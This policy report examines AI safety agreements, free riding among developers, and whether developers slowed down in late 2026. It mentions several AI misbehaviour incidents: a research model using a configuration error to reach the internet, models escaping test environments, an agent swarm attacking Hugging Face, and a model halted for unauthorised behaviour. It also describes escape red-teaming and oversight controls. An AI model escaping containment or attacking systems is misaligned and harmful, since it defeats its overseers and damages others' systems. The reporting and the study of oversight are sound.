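A comparison like this can mislead if companies join because they already expect trouble. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, note that the bias could run in either direction. They also note that few companies changed status during the study, which makes the second estimate imprecise. To correct for the bias, they predicted membership partly from conditions at a company's other plants, such as air-quality rules that made joining cheaper for the company but didn't directly affect the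 plant being studied. They still found that membership didn't reduce pollution, and in several estimates members' plants polluted more.

The results for accidents were different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents. One possible explanation for the difference between accidents and emissions is that an accident hurts a plant's owner immediately and visibly, whereas few customers know how much a plant emits. If so, a voluntary code works best where it helps companies do what they already have reason to do.

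Outside inspection alone didn't add much. The programme made third-party certification mandatory in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found that it had no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. Certification may still matter more for pollution, or when companies are penalised for failing an inspection. The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, says its members' employee safety record in 2024 was almost three times better than that of the chemical business overall. That gap could reflect the kind of company that joins as much as the effect of the programme.

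Responsible Care did help the industry in one respect. Barnett and King found that one company's accident harmed others more after a major crisis, but less after the programme began. Companies got much of this benefit whether or not they had joined. Jennifer Nash notes in her study of trade associations' environmental codes that firms can get many of an association's benefits without joining.

AI companies also share a reputation, and a pact could calm the public without making models safer. King and Lenox warn that a trade association can protect its members by changing how people see a problem instead of addressing it. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from informed outsiders, partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

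### When a rule binds only part of the supply chain

Even a penalty that works can lower safety if it applies to the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer invests in safety and performance, the specialist adds to both, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.

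In their simplest example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the two companies split equally. Adding x units of safety costs a company x². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. The developer earns 0.25 and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.4, which the product already exceeds. If the developer adds no safety, the specialist has to supply the full 0.4 itself, and the developer earns 0.2 at no cost. The developer therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, but the specialist bears the whole cost, and above 0.75 it would quit unless the developer contributed.

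A rule that covers both companies works better. If the developer must bring safety to 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, safety doubles. Each company's total profit, including what it earns from performance, rises from 0.375 to about 0.44. Both would have liked to invest more, but neither could rely on the other to do so. The rule makes their promises binding, much as an enforceable pact does for rivals.

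Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak safety minimum for specialists can backfire in every version of the model with this kind of cost, provided that both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. Minimums for the developer alone don't backfire. The model covers one developer and one specialist and leaves out competition, so a developer that fears losing customers to a safer rival might not cut back as much. Still, a pact or law that binds only the companies that deploy AI, and requires less safety work than they already do, gives developers a reason to leave that work to those companies.

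### What developers, governments and insurers could use now

Developers could adopt a participation clause themselves. Each could promise to slow down once named rivals, or rivals with a given share of computing power, make the same promise. Until then the promise barely constrains anyone, so no company has to slow down first. The clause's value depends on whether rivals believe that members would let the pact lapse without them. Any agreement between competitors about pace also raises questions under competition law, as would a deal in which one company stops research in return for another's discoveries. Sharing technology in return for restraint therefore suits governments better than companies. Companies can more easily share safety tests and tools with fellow members, though withholding these from outsiders could also make the pact a way to disadvantage competitors.

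Governments have the strongest tools. They can make membership a condition of doing business, as the United States does for brokers through FINRA, the model for a planned AI standards authority. They can also restrict chip exports to countries that stay outside a safety regime. These powers work better on a company that a government can shut down than on a foreign rival. The rules would need to cover the developers of general-purpose models as well as the businesses that adapt them.

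An insurer could refuse to cover developers outside a safety coalition, or charge them more. The nuclear insurer has this power because US rules require plant operators to carry insurance. An AI insurer would have similar power only over developers that need insurance to operate, so a government would probably have to require it first. The insurer would also need to know which developers are dangerous, and it would have far fewer past accidents to learn from than a car insurer has.

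## Which safety agreements have AI developers joined, and who has stayed out?

By December 2026 almost every leading AI developer outside China had signed at least one safety agreement, and a company could leave most of them with few consequences. Members promise mainly to check their own models and share some of the results. None of the agreements limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may build it. The European Union's code of practice has more force than the rest, because EU law applies to a company whether or not it signs.

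### The companies' own forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the same six members. The members support outside safety research through an AI Safety Fund. In March 2025 they agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that cause concern.

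Felstead describes this exchange as voluntary and notes that very few details about how it works are public. A member can apparently receive the others' warnings without contributing any, which would be free riding from inside the coalition. Members that left the Forum would lose the warnings, which gives them a small reason to stay.

The Forum admits only companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models and show a commitment to safety. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members. Felstead thinks such a body suits general principles and some sharing of information, while direct agreements between companies are better for binding commitments and close technical work. Anthropic and OpenAI worked together directly in 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's models.

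### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Meta and xAI also signed.

Signatories promised to publish frameworks for measuring their models' risks. SecurityWeek reports that they also promised to stop developing or deploying a model if it posed severe risks that they could not reduce. The promise is non-binding, and each company decides for itself which risks are severe. Governments and companies had planned to settle risk thresholds at the next summit, in France in February 2025. But its programme left out any follow-up on the companies' promises, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary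 from RUSI, a British defence think tank.

Most large Chinese developers have made their safety promises outside the Seoul agreement. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. These partly overlap with the Seoul text, including on safety testing and openness about what models can do.

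### The EU code: in full, in part or not at all

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, tests its models against it, reports to the EU's AI Office, and notifies that office of serious incidents.

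Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, because it thought the rest would hurt innovation and the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025.

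Meta refused the code, but it must still meet the AI Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does. A signatory that left would lose the simplest way to prove compliance and could still face fines of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Meta therefore differs from the outsiders in the earlier models, who avoid the whole burden of restraint by staying out.

xAI's partial signature also suggests a lesson for the design of pacts. Its objections had little to do with safety, and it would have been a full member of a code that covered safety alone.

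### Testing by government institutes

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 the British government signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that cover work with its AI Security Institute. The American and British institutes had already jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

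Companies gain expert testing, especially on weapons, where governments hold information that companies lack. The agreements are voluntary, and neither institute can block a release. A company that withdrew would lose the testers' help and perhaps some goodwill. Each company has its own agreement with an institute, so if OpenAI withdrew, Anthropic's duties would stay the same. Companies that sign with the same institute in effect share a testing arrangement, but they haven't promised one another anything.

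### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the company signatories as the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chip company Nvidia (Jensen Huang), the president of OpenAI (Greg Brockman), and Elon Musk for xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general, so the accord's name doesn't refer only to systems beyond human ability.

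The two-page text commits each company to four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes them at length:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and sees that problems are fixed
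- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same check
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports

The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they work as designed. The findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually give auditors stricter criteria.

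Companies and officials set dates on 3 December. CNA reports that the signatories agreed to announce a process for their internal controls by the end of 2026, which is also their deadline for hiring auditors. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House statement says only that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that day. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls the dates official deadlines and the Accord nonbinding.

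The Accord has no stated penalty for leaving. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Zachary Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The main consequences of leaving would be political, since a company would be breaking a public promise to a president whose government buys its products and controls its exports. A company that claimed to follow the Accord while ignoring it could also face a complaint from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business claims.

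Companies that disagreed about the danger of AI could still sign the Accord because it does not address the pace of development. Amodei had called for slower development on 12 September. Two days later Huang called such warnings irresponsible and said that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

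Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum but are not among the signatories. The White House chose whom to invite, so their absence doesn't mean they refused.

### The Paris Call

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting on 9 November 2026 that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) counts seven companies whose executives took part in the meeting, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten that signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway also signed.

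In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), governments, developers and researchers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The official text presents this as a continuation of earlier efforts, including the Seoul commitments. ABC Color reports that developers also promise to disclose their models' known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators, and create ways to shut their systems down. Non-sensitive results would go into a public repository.

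The duty to provide a shutdown mechanism has less effect on open-weight developers, which publish their models' trained parameters for anyone to download. Mistral, for example, can switch off a model on its own servers but not the copies that other people run. Evaluation before release therefore matters more for these companies.

The French announcement contains no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, 2026). Stanciuc adds that there are no shared risk limits, and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. A company that quit would at most attract bad publicity. If the public repository comes into use, a company's withdrawal would be easier to notice because its entry would be missing.

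BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign the declaration, but gives no reason. The US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, as did the leaders of Britain and Japan, whose countries are not among the six signatories either. Google's absence from the signatories is harder to explain than Meta's, since Google had accepted the EU code. Google DeepMind's general counsel had also praised the value of focused international safety summits in the UK government's press release on the Seoul commitments.

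Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI each sent an executive to Buckingham Palace on 4 December, when King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles are not meant to shape future regulation. Attending the launch committed a company to less than signing the Paris Call did.

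### A standards body without a government

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body of their own, The Straits Times reports. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who in July called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money.

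The rest of what the public knows about the plan comes from unnamed sources. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reported in late September that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which had not independently verified the report, adds that the companies first wanted federal oversight. That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

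According to Stan's summary of later reports, the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has set out its enforcement powers. The planners based it on FINRA, the brokerages' regulator. Unlike an expelled brokerage, an expelled developer could keep selling its models unless customers, insurers or governments began to require certification.

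The timing fits awkwardly with the Accord, whose signatories may have to hire their auditors before there is a body to certify them.

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He wrote that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is "over who writes them". Cohere's record is consistent with his position, because it has signed the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the Paris Call, and governments had a part in all three.

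### Who belongs to what

Each column in the table shows membership at the date in its heading. An asterisk marks developers known mainly for open-weight models.

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum (2025) | Seoul, first signatories (May 2024) | EU code (Aug 2025) | Testing with US (2024) or UK (2025) | White House Accord (Sept 2026) | Paris Call (Nov 2026) | Standards Authority (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
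| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Full | Both | Yes | Yes | Planner |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Full | Both | Yes | Yes | Planner |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Full | UK | Yes | – | Planner |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Full | – | – | Yes | – |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Full | – | – | – | – |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused | – | Yes | – | – |
| xAI | – | Yes | Safety chapter only | – | Yes | – | – |
| Nvidia | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
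| Mistral* | – | Yes | Full | – | – | Yes | – |
| Cohere | – | Yes | Full | – | – | Yes | – |
| Zhipu* | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek*, Alibaba* | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every column. Mistral, an open-weight developer, has joined some agreements, so publishing weights does not prevent membership. The larger gap is between Chinese developers and everyone else. An American summit or industry body was never likely to include Chinese developers, so their absence from those columns is weak evidence of what they would accept.

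### What brings developers in

Light duties make developers more likely to join an agreement, but they don't explain the pattern in the table. The Paris Call requires little, yet Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia have not joined it. Google and Amazon did sign the EU code, which has the most detailed duties, but signing added little to their burden because they had to meet the legal requirements anyway. The code's duties did matter to Meta and xAI, whose stated objections were about its contents.

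A government's involvement seems to matter more. Every agreement with more than six members had a government or the EU behind it. Of the two that companies organised alone, one has six members and the other has three planners. Which government is asking also matters. Meta signed in Washington but not in Brussels or Paris. Mistral and Cohere signed the Paris Call alongside their home governments, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Japan's Sakana AI and Britain's Synthesia signed it without theirs.

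It is harder to tell whether developers join because their rivals do. Companies at a summit sign on the same day, so the effect of the host's invitation cannot be separated from that of the other signatures. Zuckerberg did present the number of signatories as a merit of the Accord. In a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), he called it significant that "the leaders of every major American lab" had committed themselves.

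The EU code offers slightly better evidence, because companies announced their decisions one by one. Meta said on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, and Anthropic and Google said afterwards that they would. Meta's refusal did not stop them, perhaps because the law would bind Meta too. These few decisions by the same handful of companies can suggest an explanation but cannot settle the question.

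### Why cheap agreements do not test the theory

The earlier model of identical developers predicts that a pact will keep at most three members. The number of companies in these agreements doesn't test that prediction, which is about members that hold back for one another's benefit. Six companies signed the Accord, ten the Paris Call and 16 the Seoul commitments. Three are planning a Standards Authority, but they have agreed only to design a body that would set tests, so their number matches the model by coincidence.

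The six-developer example shows what happens when a pact requires less. There, a developer on its own chooses a restraint of 1, and six developers acting together would choose 6. Suppose instead that the pact requires a fixed restraint of m from each member. If m is 1 or less, members do only what they would have done anyway, so leaving saves nothing and all six can sign. If m is higher, a member that leaves while the others carry on goes back to 1. It saves (m² − 1)/2 in costs and loses m − 1 in benefits, so its gain from leaving is

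(m − 1)²/2

| Restraint the pact requires | Each of the six gets | Gain from leaving | Share of the possible benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.005 | 4% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 36% |
| 3 | 13.5 | 2 | 64% |
| 6 | 18 | 12.5 | 100% |

The gain from leaving at 6 is larger than the 7.5 in the earlier example because, in that example, the remaining five reduced their own restraint after the departure.

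A modest pact can therefore keep every developer in with a small reward, such as good publicity or a seat at the meetings where companies write the standards. Six developers that each adopt a restraint of 2 get 60 in total, slightly more than the 57 from a stable pact of three. A wide agreement with light duties may do as much good as a strict one with few members, as long as its duties go beyond what companies already do.

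Nobody has measured whether the Accord's duties change how signatories behave. Anthropic had already promised to give outside evaluators access before it signed. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments, so they had their own reasons to strengthen their controls. The Accord adds new requirements for signatories that had no outside auditor or board committee, but those companies still choose how strict their controls will be.

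Testing the theory would require an agreement that makes its members give something up, benefits companies that stay out, and lets members leave. The EU code fails the second and third conditions because the law applies to everyone who sells in the EU. The Forum fails the second because its warnings go only to members. The Seoul promise to stop comes closest, but a company gives up nothing until one of its models crosses the company's own risk threshold. The promise would test the theory if that company then had to hold back a model it could sell while a rival carried on.

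## Did the developers who called for a slower pace in 2026 slow down?

Between September and December 2026, the leaders of several AI companies publicly called for the industry to develop its models more slowly. They signed no agreement to do so, and a company that carried on at full speed faced no penalty. Because holding back puts a company at a disadvantage, these months come closer to a test of free riding than any of the signed agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic each postponed some work, partly for their own reasons, but there is no public evidence that the industry as a whole slowed down.

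### From a promise to pause to a call for a slower pace

Anthropic had once promised to pause development if its safeguards fell short. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed safety regime, so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company argued, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. The first half of this argument matches the earlier example in which a lone pause achieves nothing because the least careful developer sets the danger for everyone.

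In June Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. The blog Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". A pact that needs every developer to join has the same weakness, because one refusal releases all the others.

On 12 September Amodei proposed a step that Anthropic would take whatever its rivals did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, but taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it. His plan had three steps:

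- Embedded evaluators: each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

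Only the first step bound Anthropic alone. It affects how much outsiders can see but does not limit how fast the company works. The limits on speed were in the second step, which needed the other companies.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei, while Hassabis and Musk backed the direction. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman said a few days later that he saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. He also said that OpenAI now wrote a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run is safe, before any run it expected to make a model much more capable.

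On 15 September, Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

### What each company did

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay. By then, OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security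 concerns*.

On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Two days later, while OpenAI's training was still paused, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and initially restricted access to it, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

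In October Anthropic kept its promise on evaluators and filed its prospectus for a stock market listing. The prospectus disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in pretraining, the first stage of training, for a new model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and on 19 November it completed the largest listing on record, raising $81 billion.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation and announced the steps Anthropic was taking in the meantime. It had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research that makes future models more capable, except for research on safety and security. Mathur, in *Anthropic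 pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Within hours, Altman and Greg Brockman published a shorter text, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety techniques improve. It also called for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Their preferred measure was perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better), and OpenAI began publishing its own scores. Altman and Brockman did not specify a threshold, timetable or enforcer.

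On the same day, Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. The endorsement was a statement of principle and did not commit Google to any particular pace of development.

### Delays with other causes

Four steps between September and November held something back:

| Step | Length | Reason the company gave | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
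| OpenAI paused training | 11 days | A model had reached the internet | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour | The model is not on sale |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining | At least six weeks | Security of its models, better alignment | A line in the prospectus, without dates |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Two weeks per model | A trial of a waiting period | Anthropic's announcement |

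OpenAI's two steps followed problems with its own models. A company with no interest in a common pace might well have done the same, since a model that escapes its test environment can attack other people's systems and lead to lawsuits or regulation. The pause may have delayed OpenAI, but it ended as soon as OpenAI judged that its repairs were done.

Anthropic's delay is a less clear case. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted it. According to the prospectus, the delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft. Preventing theft helps the public, since a thief could remove the safeguards, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property.

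The listing raises a further doubt. Tech Trenches points out that the same delay appeared in October as a risk for investors and at the end of November as an example of leadership on safety, and that Anthropic's warnings that year repeatedly came near launches or fundraising. The blog concedes that it cannot prove anyone timed them. It also believes that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay. OpenAI planned to postpone its own listing, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026).

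Anthropic had also held a model back for longer before anyone called for a common pace. It withheld Mythos from release between February and June, and Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead.

### What embedded evaluators can check

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when it starts training one, unless the company admits them as evaluators. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what they cover.

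Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing biological and chemical weapons risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, and each still chooses its own reviewers. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because reading the internal documents alone would take most of their time (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Global Security Mag).

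An earlier METR project gives some idea of what evaluators can achieve. METR spent the 11 weeks to 29 October studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Three unreleased models had finished training between July and October, the last in September or October.

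Anthropic was therefore still speeding up in the year when its chief executive called for a slower pace. But METR finished its estimate only seven weeks after the September essay, and the estimate covers a full year, so it mostly describes the period before the call and cannot show whether progress slowed afterwards.

METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that details of what drives the speed-up would help others go faster.

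That defence has some force, because rivals trying to pace one another need to know how fast each is moving, which METR published, more than how it is doing so. The access also exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible.

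Evaluators with this kind of access could confirm when pretraining starts, or whether researchers respect the 14 days. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei did not say anyone would check this. The rule also exempts safety research, and Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies.

### Are the delays too small to matter?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive because of the pretraining delay. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) puts the median effect at two or three days, though he thinks his group's model understates it slightly. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. If Lifland is right that the delay barely slows Anthropic's research, it also does little to help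 rivals catch up.

The 14-day rule would do more. If Anthropic followed it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland's group projects a median delay of about two weeks to full automation of that research and about four weeks to automation of nearly all office work. The 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

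Anthropic finished a new model every five or six weeks between July and October. At that pace, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research for a third of the time or a little more. With a 60-day wait, researchers would have at best the second newest model for this work, because a new one would always be finished before the wait ended.

Lifland would go much further, pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, and that the American lead over China is much shorter. Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also want to stop training new models entirely, according to Ya Libnan. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

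### Unilateral steps as a route to law

Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and presented Anthropic's own steps as a first attempt to follow rules that he wants Congress to impose on every frontier developer. The rules would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and the waiting period, and would let the government block models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities. Anthropic had already argued in June, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that laws requiring developers to publish their safety practices were no longer sufficient.

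Amodei also expects rivals to copy good practice without a law, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practices. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that spreading these practices justifies the faster pace, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

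David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to burden smaller competitors. The costs of complying would be fixed, and a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford them more easily than a newcomer. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked in October, and it strengthens the suspicion that the company's public and private positions differed. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk that more than 50 people would be killed or seriously injured or that damage would exceed a billion dollars. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Days after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise that part, and Amodei's November text would let states go further than federal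 law in most areas.

Eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had not passed a safety law. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that the Democrats' midterm victories had made one more likely.

### Free riding, fear or too little time

The best explanation for the releases is that the developers had too little time to change their plans. Anthropic could hardly have planned Opus 5.5 in the ten days after the essay, and the models that finished training in September or October were probably under way before it. Google must also have prepared Gemini 4 long before OpenAI paused. But a company can set itself a speed limit just by deciding to, and Anthropic took eleven weeks to adopt its 14-day rule, the nearest thing to one.

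Fear of falling behind fits more of the record than free riding does. Google's launch during OpenAI's pause looks like free riding, but a rival gains little from an 11-day pause. Anthropic cited fear of being overtaken when it weakened its pledge in February, and it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and said that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

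These are the companies' own explanations, and they are flattering, since a company that blames its rivals for its speed need not admit that it prefers to race. The request for a law doesn't show that they raced out of fear either, because a free rider would also welcome a rule that bound everyone if it gained more from the others' restraint than it lost from its own. The two motives would lead to different choices only if a company could see that its rivals were holding back, in which case a company that had raced out of fear would slow down and a free rider would carry on. No developer was in that position in 2026, because none could observe its rivals' training.

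## When does a safety coalition become a cartel?

Developers who don't know what safety standards their rivals follow could share their standards and agree on common limits. But a cartel might also want its members to produce less or improve their products more slowly. Courts use antitrust law to distinguish a safety coalition from a cartel, and how hard this is depends on what the developers do together.

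| What members do | Example | How it could harm competition | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share information about dangers | Warning one another of a flaw in a model | Members may also learn one another's plans | Low, if the information is technical |
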